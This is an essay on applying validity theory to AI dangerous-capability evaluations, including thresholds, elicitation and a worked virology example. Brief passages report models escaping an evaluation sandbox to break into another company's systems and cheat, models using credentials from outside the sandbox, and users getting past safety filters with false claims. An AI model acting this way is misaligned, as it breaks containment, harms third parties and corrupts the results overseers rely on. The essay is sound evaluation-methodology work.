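# Construct Validity and the Justification of Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

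## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and what is concluded from them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could contribute to severe harm, either through misuse or by acting on its own. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. The companies that develop AI models run them before releasing a model, as do some government institutes and nonprofit groups. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, who may use it, and which safeguards to apply.

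The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that companies and governments rely in part on these evaluations when making highly consequential release decisions. It also describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. Companies and governments are therefore basing these decisions partly on results whose meaning is still disputed.

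### The main kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind is a written knowledge test. Evaluators give the model a fixed set of questions, mark its answers against a key, and usually compare its score with that of human experts. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, a skill people normally learn by working in a lab. Written tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but they quickly become less useful as models improve. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, appeared in July 2024. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting faulty laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

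Agent tasks test what a model does when it can act. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through many steps without a person approving each one. Evaluators place it in a closed computer environment (a sandbox), give it a goal, and check whether it achieves that goal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a cybersecurity evaluation of this kind that OpenAI was running in July 2026. The models under test escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The episode showed real offensive skill, but it also showed that a high score on such a task may come from a route the test's designers never intended.

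Evaluators often summarize results on agent tasks as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, regardless of how long the model runs. The same model has a shorter horizon at 80% success than at 50%. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, report that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

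An uplift trial compares two groups of people attempting the same task. One group has the model's help, and the other works without it, usually with ordinary internet access. The difference between their results is the uplift. CSIS describes a wet-lab trial in which 153 participants worked through a multistage biological procedure, some with help from mid-2025 models. Weapons law and treaties stop researchers from testing the dangerous procedure itself, so they often substitute a similar but harmless one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The trials are also slow enough that newer models can overtake the tested ones before the results appear.

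In expert red-teaming, a specialist such as a virologist or a professional hacker probes the model without a fixed list of questions, choosing each new question according to where the model has seemed strong or evasive. Developers tend to use it alongside other kinds of evaluation. For example, the biology chapter of one Anthropic system card (the document a developer publishes to describe a model and its testing) lists expert red-teaming and a separate round with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as well as virology tasks and two uplift trials. The drawback of this adaptability is that the findings can change with the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

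### Capability, propensity and elicitation

All four kinds can be used to test what a model is able to do. This is different from what it tends to do, which the literature calls its propensity. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which establish whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which establish whether it is inclined to.

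Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a November 2026 model, show how much a model's ability to do something dangerous can differ from its inclination to do it. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so a loss of skill is a poor explanation for the fall. The newer model appears less inclined to break out, and someone who read the 3.1% as a measure of ability would wrongly conclude that it is the least capable of the three.

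According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a developer whose model performs strongly in hacking or biology may make it refuse certain tasks for the general public. If the model lies or takes actions it wasn't assigned, the developer may instead disclose the behaviour or delay the release.

A dangerous capability matters even in a model that behaves well, because a user may find a way around the good behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its makers did not intend. On that view, testers should look for the best performance a model can give. Bringing out that performance is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, further training (fine-tuning),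 or software that organises the model's work over many steps (scaffolding). In its test of covert influence campaigns, for example, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

Weak elicitation produces low scores that look reassuring. Bengio and colleagues note reports that outside groups, using scaffolding, elicited more cyber capability from some models than pre-release testing had measured. A score therefore depends on the test set-up as well as the model, and may change if the set-up does.

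### Thresholds and safeguards

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's policy, or a rule, requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds usually describe an effect in the world. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two that Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. Neither definition includes a test or a score, so someone has to judge which results would mean that a model has reached the threshold.

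Safeguards are measures meant to prevent the misuse of a model's capabilities. Some are added around the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Others restrict who may use the model or protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Safeguards are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who got past filters by claiming a legitimate research purpose or by asking about lesser-known chemical weapons.

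Researchers set out the link between tests and safeguards in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues argued that evaluation results should inform decisions about training, deployment and security, and that a sufficiently worrying result should delay or pause a training run. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed standard protocols under which a risk assessment, informed by dangerous-capability evaluations, would determine whether a developer deploys a model freely, with restrictions or not at all. They expected that in many cases the model would be deployed with appropriate safeguards.

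Starting in 2023, several developers wrote versions of this into published policies, now known as frontier AI safety frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers voluntarily committed to publishing one, and in 2025, 12 companies issued or updated theirs. Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to taking a stated action if a model reaches a stated capability.

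The actions differ a good deal. Bengio and colleagues compared the 2025 versions of the frameworks, some of which developers have since replaced. OpenAI's framework required safeguards and security controls at its "High" level. At its "Critical" level, it also required a halt to further development until those protections met a higher standard. Meta ruled out release at its own "High" level. Amazon allowed public deployment above a threshold only with appropriate mitigations, while NVIDIA mainly required more senior people to approve the risk assessment. xAI took a different approach and set its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks. This removes the need to judge when a model has crossed a threshold, but the difficulty is then in establishing whether the benchmark tracks the danger.

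So far, thresholds have more often changed how a model is released than prevented its release. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional protections after tests triggered an alert or failed to rule out a dangerous level of biological capability.

In the newest example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that use the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has filters that block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests. Organisations that pass vetting can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. Thresholds can also change, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

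### The conclusions people draw

Four conclusions recur in what developers publish about their results, and they differ in kind as well as in strength.

The most modest conclusion is that a model is more capable than its predecessor or than some other model. Help Net Security reported that on Anthropic's benchmark of 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, 81.3%. If both models faced the same tasks under similar elicitation, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, Mythos 5.2 is better at this task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a broader claim, that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Supporting that claim also requires deciding which tests count and how much. Even then, the comparison doesn't establish how dangerous either model is, since two models can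 differ clearly while both are harmless or both are alarming.

To say that a model is "below the threshold" is to make a rule-out claim, a claim that the model lacks the ability the threshold describes. A low score supports this claim only if the testers brought out the model's best performance, the tasks cover that ability, and somebody knows roughly how a model at the threshold would have scored. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

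Developers sometimes support a rule-out claim by comparing one model with another. In June 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research, on the ground that the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Whatever Sonnet 5 scored, the comparison supports this conclusion only if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold.

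The conclusion "we cannot rule out the threshold" means that the evidence does not show the model to be below the threshold. It does not mean that the model has crossed it, and it is true of some harmless models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant capability level, but the company could not exclude that further testing would, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Bad tests undermine a claim that a model is below the threshold, but they make it easier to conclude that the threshold cannot be ruled out, because a developer that learns little from its evaluations can rule out little.

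The broadest conclusion drawn from these evaluations is that a model is "safe to release", which a capability score alone cannot justify. That conclusion also depends on the model's safeguards, its likely users, the obstacles those users would still face, and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. For some years developers could avoid most of these questions. If a model did badly on every test, they could argue that it was too incapable to be dangerous, so "below the threshold" came close to meaning "safe to release". Transformer reported that this argument was weakening as models approached top scores. A top score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer then needs another reason to think it safe, such as evidence that the safeguards work.

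Fable and Mythos are two forms of one underlying model with the same abilities, one released to the public and the other only to vetted organisations. The capability results are the same for both release decisions, so the difference must come from the safeguards and from who the users are. According to CSIS, the same model can create very different levels of risk depending on whether the user is a novice, a trained expert or a state programme, because each already has a different share of what is needed to cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision about how much risk is acceptable.

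The o3 virology score bears differently on each of the four conclusions. If an earlier model did worse on the same test, the score supports the comparison. It makes "below the threshold" harder to defend, since the developer can no longer argue that the model knows too little, and it is consistent with "we cannot rule it out". It is weak evidence about whether a novice with o3 could produce a virus, because the test involved neither novices nor a laboratory. It does not show that releasing the model would be unsafe, because that also depends on the safeguards.

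A score justifies the conclusion that a model is safe to release only if several conditions hold. The model's behaviour in the test has to reflect what it can do, the tasks have to represent the ability that the threshold refers to, and the tests have to reveal how far that ability would help real people do real harm. Somebody also has to show that the safeguards reduce the remaining risk to a level that is reasonable to accept. The conclusion that a model is more capable than its predecessor can be true even if most of these conditions fail.

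## How validity theory gets from a score to a justified conclusion

Psychologists and educational testers faced this problem long before anyone tested an AI model. Schools and employers use exams and aptitude tests, which sample a small part of a person's behaviour, to infer things about that person that nobody can observe directly. Validity theory is the study of when such conclusions are sound. It began to take its present form in the 1950s, and specialists still disagree about what "validity" should cover.

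### Constructs and the relations that give them meaning

One way to defend a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, the real-world outcome that the scores should predict. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, though a block test may predict something he does care about. Another way is to define the whole range of relevant tasks and draw the test questions systematically from it. Cronbach and Meehl were mainly concerned with cases where neither approach is enough, because nobody accepts any criterion or any list of tasks as fully adequate.

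Dangerous capabilities are such a case. The natural criterion for a bioweapons test is a real attempt to build a weapon, which researchers cannot stage. It is also hard to list everything a novice would need help with, because novices get stuck in different places.

In validity theory, a construct is an attribute that testers assume people have and expect to affect their test performance, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments. A construct can't be observed directly, so its meaning comes from the laws that relate it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of laws a nomological network. The network can be sketchy, especially for a new construct, but some of its laws must involve observable facts. Otherwise, no result could count against the claim that a test measures the construct.

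Their main illustration is an invented test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating can simply report that correlation and describe the experiment. If the tester also claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The tester then needs more evidence. In the example, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. If X measured ambition, it should have correlated with class and vocational aims, so that explanation now looks weak. The case for anxiety depends on the absence of correlations the theory does not predict as well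 as the presence of those it does.

The same reasoning applies to a test of whether a model can help with virology work. If the test measures that ability, models with higher scores should also do better on other laboratory problems, and people who use those models should get further in laboratory work. The scores should change little when someone rewords the questions or changes the answer format. A developer who reports only a score has not tested these predictions.

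Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of how much of the variation in scores the construct accounts for, not a yes-or-no answer, and they showed how to put bounds on that share. For example, a test might be meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of their reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If they correlate 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the part that does. The share due to creativity therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. This is a good method for AI evaluators to borrow, but psychologists have mostly not used it. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers quantify construct validity as recommended, so nobody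 knows how valid many popular measures are.

People must also share most of a network before evidence can settle their disagreements. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one person who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Similarly, a developer may count only working laboratory instructions as "serious help" to a novice, while a regulator may also count help with planning and buying equipment.

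### Messick's unified view and its two threats

In a 1989 handbook chapter, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, treated comparisons with a criterion and checks on content as parts of the case for construct validity rather than as alternatives to it. He defined validity as a single judgement of how far evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores", and much of the later argument has been about the word "actions".

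In 1995 Messick sorted validity evidence into six aspects. Content evidence shows whether the tasks cover the construct, and substantive evidence shows whether test-takers solve them by the processes the theory predicts. Structural evidence shows whether the scoring fits how the parts of the construct relate to each other. Generalizability evidence shows whether results hold across tasks, settings and groups. External evidence shows how the results relate to other measures, and consequential evidence shows what happens when people use the scores.

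The argument from a score to a conclusion faces two threats throughout. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. For instance, a written virology test with no photographs of failed cultures leaves out a kind of problem that a novice is likely to bring to a model. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* retells an example in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line was so close to the packers that people with longer arms found it cramped, so the men's lower scores partly reflected their arm length. An automatic grader that rejects correct answers because of their format would similarly distort a model's score.

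Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that irrelevant influences are hard to detect because they can push scores up or down. Leaked questions raise a model's score, and refusals lower it. These errors have very different consequences in a dangerous-capability evaluation. An inflated score may lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, whereas a score that is too low may lead it to release a dangerous one without adequate safeguards.

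Messick gave an example in 1975 of a child who does badly on a spelling test that a teacher reads aloud. The teacher can report that the child failed to spell the words. To report that the child is unable to spell them, the teacher has to exclude other explanations, such as poor motivation, inattention and deafness. A rule-out claim is also a claim of inability. The evaluator knows only that the model failed until someone excludes other explanations for its low score, such as a refusal, a poor prompt or a broken tool.

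### From score to decision in four inferences

Messick's framework made almost any fact about a test relevant to its validity, which could leave evaluators unsure where to start. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, organised validation around an argument. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, summarises this approach in two steps. The evaluator first specifies the claims that an interpretation or use of the scores involves, which Kane calls the interpretation/use argument, and then examines whether those claims are justified, which is the validity argument. Kane's approach is structured around four inferences.

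Scoring goes from what the test-taker did to a number. It depends on a correct answer key, consistent marking and proper test conditions.

Generalization is the step from the score on these particular tasks to the average score the test-taker would get across all the tasks that might equally well have appeared. Kane calls that larger set the universe of generalization. For a school qualification, it is the range of tasks that the assessment might reasonably have included, given the syllabus, according to the Cambridge Assessment article *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015).

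Extrapolation is the inference from that universe to performance outside the test. A student who does well on every possible exam question in chemistry may be clumsy with real chemicals. More questions of the same kind will not reveal this, so the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test or a good theoretical reason to expect performance in the two settings to agree.

The decision inference uses a rule, such as "admit everyone who scores above 60%", to get from a conclusion about the test-taker to an action. Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions for this inference from Kane. The rule should reflect the benefits and drawbacks of the action, be fair to different groups, and not harm the wider system. A school exam fails the last condition if it leads teachers to drop everything it does not cover.

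Freiesleben and Zezulka describe this procedure as defining the intended inference, stating the conditions under which it would be valid, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. In practice, evaluators go through these steps more than once, starting again each time with the narrowed inference.

This is why validity theorists mostly speak of validating an interpretation or a use rather than a test. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The o3 virology score, for instance, can support a comparison with an earlier model and still be weak evidence about what a novice could do. Calling a set of questions a "validated benchmark" therefore means little unless one also says what it has been validated for.

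Bolder claims need more evidence because they rest on more assumptions, any of which can fail. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine an AI system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook needs fairly little extra evidence, since Olympiad problems often use similar techniques. The claim that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning needs much more. "This model gives a novice no serious help" is also a bold claim, although it sounds modest, because it covers every way a model might help, including ways that nobody thought to test.

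Kane compared the inferences to the spans of a bridge. One failed span can make the bridge useless even if the others are intact, so Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that researchers should concentrate on the weakest points. In the Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* (2022), a specialist in American school testing who likes the approach warns that a full network of claims and supporting grounds can overwhelm people so much that they carry out no studies. The specialist also complains that neither the profession's standards nor most of its leading theorists explain how to weigh the pieces of evidence against each other. Attaching a probability to each inference gives a rough picture of how the evidence combines.

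### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 35% on a hypothetical written test of virology troubleshooting. Its developer concludes that the model would give a novice no serious help, and so releases it without extra biological safeguards. The table lists the assumptions the developer has made, most of them unstated.

| Inference | Assumption | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The answer key is right, and graders apply it consistently. | Independent experts re-mark a sample of the answers. |
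| Scoring | Wrong answers come from lack of ability, and not from refusals, weak prompts or format errors. | Evaluators read the transcripts and rerun the test with better prompts and a version of the model that does not refuse. |
| Generalization | The questions are a fair sample of written troubleshooting problems. | Other experts write a second set, and the model takes both. |
| Generalization | The test is long enough, and the result does not depend on one lucky or unlucky run. | Evaluators calculate a confidence interval and repeat the runs. |
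| Extrapolation | Written troubleshooting covers most of the help that a novice needs. | Laboratory specialists break down the whole task and compare it with the test. |
| Extrapolation | A score of 35% is too low to be useful to a novice. | Novices take the same test without the model, which gives a baseline. |
| Extrapolation | A model with a low written score gives little help in a laboratory. | Researchers run uplift trials on harmless procedures, with several models whose scores differ. |
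| Decision | Novices are the users who matter for this release. | The developer examines who will have access and what they already know. |
| Decision | The release rule gives proper weight to both kinds of error. | The developer estimates how often each error would occur and how much harm it would do. |

Statistics can address part of the generalization inference. If the test has 100 independent questions, the standard error of a 35% score is the square root of 0.35 × 0.65 / 100, or about 0.048, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 44%. With 400 questions, it would run from about 30% to 40%. If several questions concern the same experiment, they are not fully independent, and the true interval is wider. Leaked questions matter less here because a leak would normally have raised the score.

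Extrapolation is much harder, and a longer test would not make it easier. A novice might need help with only a few obstacles, and the 35% of questions that the model gets right might cover them. A novice can also ask the same question several times and try out the answers. The model might be poor at diagnosing failed experiments but good at finding sources or planning the work. A model could also score far above 35% and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

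Suppose now that a well-informed reviewer gives the scoring inference a probability of 0.95. If the scoring is sound, the reviewer gives generalization a probability of 0.9. Extrapolation gets only 0.4, given that the first two hold, because nobody has run an uplift trial. If all of that is right, the reviewer thinks it 0.9 likely that the release rule is a good one. The probability that every link holds is the product:

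0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.31

Better evidence on the early links, scoring and generalization, would raise the product only from about 0.31 to 0.36, even if the developer re-marked every answer and wrote thousands of new questions until both links were certain. A trial that raised extrapolation from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the product to about 0.62. Adding written questions is usually cheaper than running laboratory trials, so a developer can easily put its effort into the evidence that raises the product least.

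The 0.31 describes how strongly this particular argument supports the conclusion that the model is harmless. The probability that the model is harmless may well be higher, because a model can be harmless even when the argument for its harmlessness is bad. The probabilities also have to be conditional, because the same fault can affect several links. If refusals lowered the score, they would probably lower it on a second set of questions too, and the close match between the two results would look like confirmation.

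The same evidence supports a narrower claim much better. The claim "With these prompts, the model answers about a third of written troubleshooting questions of this kind correctly" depends only on the scoring and generalization inferences, and the probability that both hold is about 0.86.

### Whether validity belongs to the test, the score or the use

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected much of this approach in their 2004 article *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test, regardless of what anyone wants to conclude from it. For example, a mercury thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand, and it would still measure temperature even if every user misread it.

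For AI, the disagreement matters most when a score predicts danger without measuring it. Newer models tend to improve on many tests at once, so across a series of them, scores on a history quiz might correlate well with how much each model helps people in a laboratory. An evaluator who follows Kane could defend the quiz as a rough predictor if the evidence supported that use. On Borsboom's view, the quiz would not test biological capability, because that capability does not cause the scores. If a developer removed biology papers from the next model's training data, or added many more, the model's biological capability would change but its quiz scores hardly would, and the old correlation would mislead anyone who relied on it.

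The causal view also suggests experiments that psychologists can rarely run. Researchers can copy a model, train one copy on virology, leave the other alone and see which scores change. A virology test's validity would be doubtful if its scores stayed flat after effective training, or if they rose after training in exam technique alone. But the causal view first requires that the attribute exist, and it remains an open question whether "the ability to help a novice make a pathogen" is a single property of a model.

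Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary. In their view, the causal account describes what it is for a test to measure something, and the argument-based account describes how people can justify their conclusions. This seems right for dangerous-capability evaluations, because evidence about causes would make extrapolation to a new model far more secure but would not justify the decision to release that model.

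Cizek's objection concerns that last step. He accepts that validity is about interpretations, but thinks Messick's definition wrongly combined what a score means with whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Suppose a state uses an end-of-course biology exam to award high-school diplomas. A close match between the exam and the biology curriculum would not show that the diploma rule is a good one, and if the rule persuaded more students to stay in school, that would not show that the exam tests biology well.

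Cizek proposes defending a score's meaning and its use separately, each with its own evidence. Evidence for the meaning comes from test content, how test-takers arrive at their answers, predicted relationships with other variables, and how the test maker built and ran the test. Evidence for the use comes from consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness. The meaning must be defended first, since it would be reckless to act on a score that nobody understands, but a well-supported meaning does not determine what decision to make. He adds that nobody has produced the single integrated judgement that Messick called for.

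Others disagree. The Center for Assessment piece argues that nearly all tests exist to support some action, so consequences are central to validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka take a middle position. They agree that a sound interpretation does not by itself justify a use, but they analyze interpretation and use together, partly because the consequences of an error should affect how much evidence people demand.

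Whichever vocabulary one prefers, Cizek's distinction is useful for AI because developers often defend the score when they need to defend the release. Even if further research fully confirmed that the model with the 35% score gives novices no serious help, the developer would still have to consider trained users, the strength of its safeguards and how much risk is acceptable. Conversely, a year without an attack after release would be weak evidence that the test measured the right thing. The same interpretation of a score can also justify one use and not another. The 35% might be good enough for deciding which of several models to put through an expensive uplift trial first, where a mistake wastes some time, but not nearly good enough for deciding to skip the trial. Different people may also be responsible for defending the score and defending its use, and the professional testing Standards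 divide the work between those who make a test and those who use its scores.

### Carrying the theory into AI evaluation

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim someone wants to make and ask whether it concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which cannot. If the claim is about the criterion the test measured, the main questions are whether the tasks cover that criterion and whether the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about a different criterion, the evaluator also has to show that one predicts the other. A claim about a construct needs the most support, including evidence that the score agrees with other measures of the construct and differs from measures of other things.

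Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, which is decent support for the claim that a model with a high score can answer such questions. The claim that it can answer scientific questions in general needs further evidence, such as GPQA scores predicting results on real graduate exams, and they found no such evidence in the paper that introduced the test. The claim that the model can reason has even weaker support, because a high score might come from memory and specialised knowledge.

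In the virology example, accuracy on the written questions is a criterion. How much further novices get in a laboratory with the model's help is also a criterion, at least for a harmless substitute procedure, and an uplift trial measures it directly. If test makers could show across many models that the written score predicts the trial result, they could use the cheap test in place of the expensive trial without settling what "virology capability" is. Otherwise, they have to base their argument on the construct, which requires a network like the one Cronbach and Meehl described. Salaudeen and colleagues think the whole field is missing an explicit network for AI constructs. They also want the standard of evidence to rise with the possible harm, and each stakeholder to state the largest risk it will accept before anyone makes the decision.

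Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's inferences to machine-learning benchmarks and test the result on two cases. The first is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main measure of progress in computer vision. When other researchers rebuilt the test set following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Results on other image collections show a similar pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is much stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model will be wrong.

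If the same is true of dangerous-capability evaluations, they support comparisons between models better than threshold claims. Saying that a model is better than its predecessor requires only a stable ranking, whereas saying that it is below a threshold requires its absolute score to mean something outside the test. The ImageNet result does not prove this for language models and biology, and rankings are not always stable. In the second case, when researchers drew repeated samples from the evaluation data, the top model for one outcome changed more than half the time.

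That second case is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which comes close to a rule-out claim. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years, and 160 teams competed to predict how the children were doing at age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. These low scores were not enough to show that life outcomes are unpredictable.

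That conclusion follows from the scores only if the teams tried a wide enough range of methods with enough data, and the data included the facts that matter. The range of methods was good, but the data were limited, with nearly 13,000 variables for about 4,200 families. Later interviews with 40 of the families revealed facts the survey had missed. For example, one girl had a strong social network outside her immediate family, which helped explain why her grades were better than the models had predicted. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor.

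An evaluator who says that a model cannot help a novice makes the same kind of inference, from "nobody got a good result" to "no good result is possible". Elicitation corresponds to the teams' range of methods, and task coverage corresponds to the facts in the survey. Even the results of 160 independent teams did not justify the strong conclusion about life outcomes.

Human test results can make it look safer than it is to infer a model's practical skill from its score. A person who can diagnose a failed experiment on paper has usually spent time in a laboratory, and examiners rely on that connection when they treat a written mark as a sign of practical skill. A model can learn to answer the questions without laboratory experience, or fail them and still have other useful knowledge. Freiesleben and Zezulka warn against simply giving language models tests designed for humans, because it is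 unclear how closely a model's workings resemble human thought. A human expert's score on the same virology test is a useful comparison, but a model's laboratory skill has to be established separately.

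## Who must justify each use of a score

Evidence costs money, so it matters who has to produce it. In educational and psychological testing, the main document on this is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). Their *Open Access Files* include the full text of the current edition, from 2014. The *Standards* calls the test maker the "test developer" and the score user the "test user".

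### What the 2014 edition requires

According to the chapter on validity, validation is "the joint responsibility of the test developer and the test user." The developer has to supply evidence and a rationale for the interpretations and uses it intends. The user is "ultimately responsible for evaluating the evidence in the particular setting" where it applies the test. A user who wants to interpret or use scores in a way the developer has not supported has to provide the validity evidence for it. Other researchers may add useful findings but have no duty to do so.

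Under Standard 1.1, the test maker must state how people should interpret and use the scores, which test-takers the test is for, and what construct it assesses. Standard 1.2 also requires a summary of the evidence, including findings that count against the intended use. Standard 1.3 requires a strong caution to potential users about common or likely interpretations that nobody has evaluated or that the evidence contradicts, and a specific warning if past experience suggests misuse. If nobody has validated an interpretation for a given use, then under Standard 1.4 "it is incumbent on the user to justify the new interpretation for that use".

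Several of the technical duties would carry over to AI easily. A test maker who claims that coaching barely affects scores has to document the size of the effect, and a benchmark author who claims the same about training on similar questions would have to do likewise. If a validity argument relies on expert judgement, the report has to describe the experts' qualifications, whether they worked independently and how far they agreed. A red-team report could include all of this. Test makers also have to point out where the conditions of a validation study differ from ordinary testing. For a benchmark, the conditions would differ if its author allowed one attempt per question in the validation study and its users allowed ten.

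The test maker and the user share responsibility for justifying how a score is used. If the maker recommends a use, it must provide the evidence for it, and a user who keeps to that use only has to judge whether the evidence is good and applies to the case at hand. The maker must also warn against likely uses that it does not recommend. Standard 1.4 requires a user with a new purpose to justify that use with a rationale, and with new evidence only "if necessary", so the user may rely on earlier studies of similar tests where they are relevant.

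Cizek argues that even a well-supported interpretation of a score does not settle whether to use the test, and the 2014 edition gives an example. In it, a personality test used in hiring predicts job performance, but some applicants think it invades their privacy and think less of the company. One employer might drop the test for that reason and another might keep it, and each would have to defend its choice.

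### How the user's duty developed

An APA committee produced the first version of the Standards in 1954 as a set of recommendations. An earlier APA committee on ethics had suggested a seal of approval for good tests. The chair of the 1954 committee later explained in a National Academies publication that his group rejected the idea because any test has many possible uses, and a seal could not show which uses were sound. Approving a test for one purpose might also have discouraged people from trying it for others. The committee wanted test makers to answer a set of questions so that a trained user could decide whether a test suited the local purpose.

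Users therefore had to justify how they used a score, but were also free to experiment with new uses. That freedom is harmless when an AI researcher tries a benchmark as a rough guide to something new, but much riskier when a developer tries a new use by removing a safeguard.

The National Research Council's *Potential Strategies for Promoting Appropriate Test Use* (1998) quotes the committee's conclusion that "ultimate responsibility for improvement of testing rests on the shoulders of test users." According to EBSCO, the 1954 document also required users to validate a test for their intended purposes, which made both the publisher and the user responsible for validation.

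AERA, APA and NCME's *History of the Standards* lists a companion document for achievement tests in 1955, followed by joint editions in 1966, 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014. The National Research Council notes that as testing spread, each revision up to 1985 reflected growing concern about the effects of using tests. By 1999, the user's duty was worded much as it is now. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) gives that edition's Standard 1.4, which required users who employed a test in an unvalidated way to justify "the new use". Another 1999 standard made users responsible for obtaining evidence of validity and reliability for any purpose that had little or no documentation.

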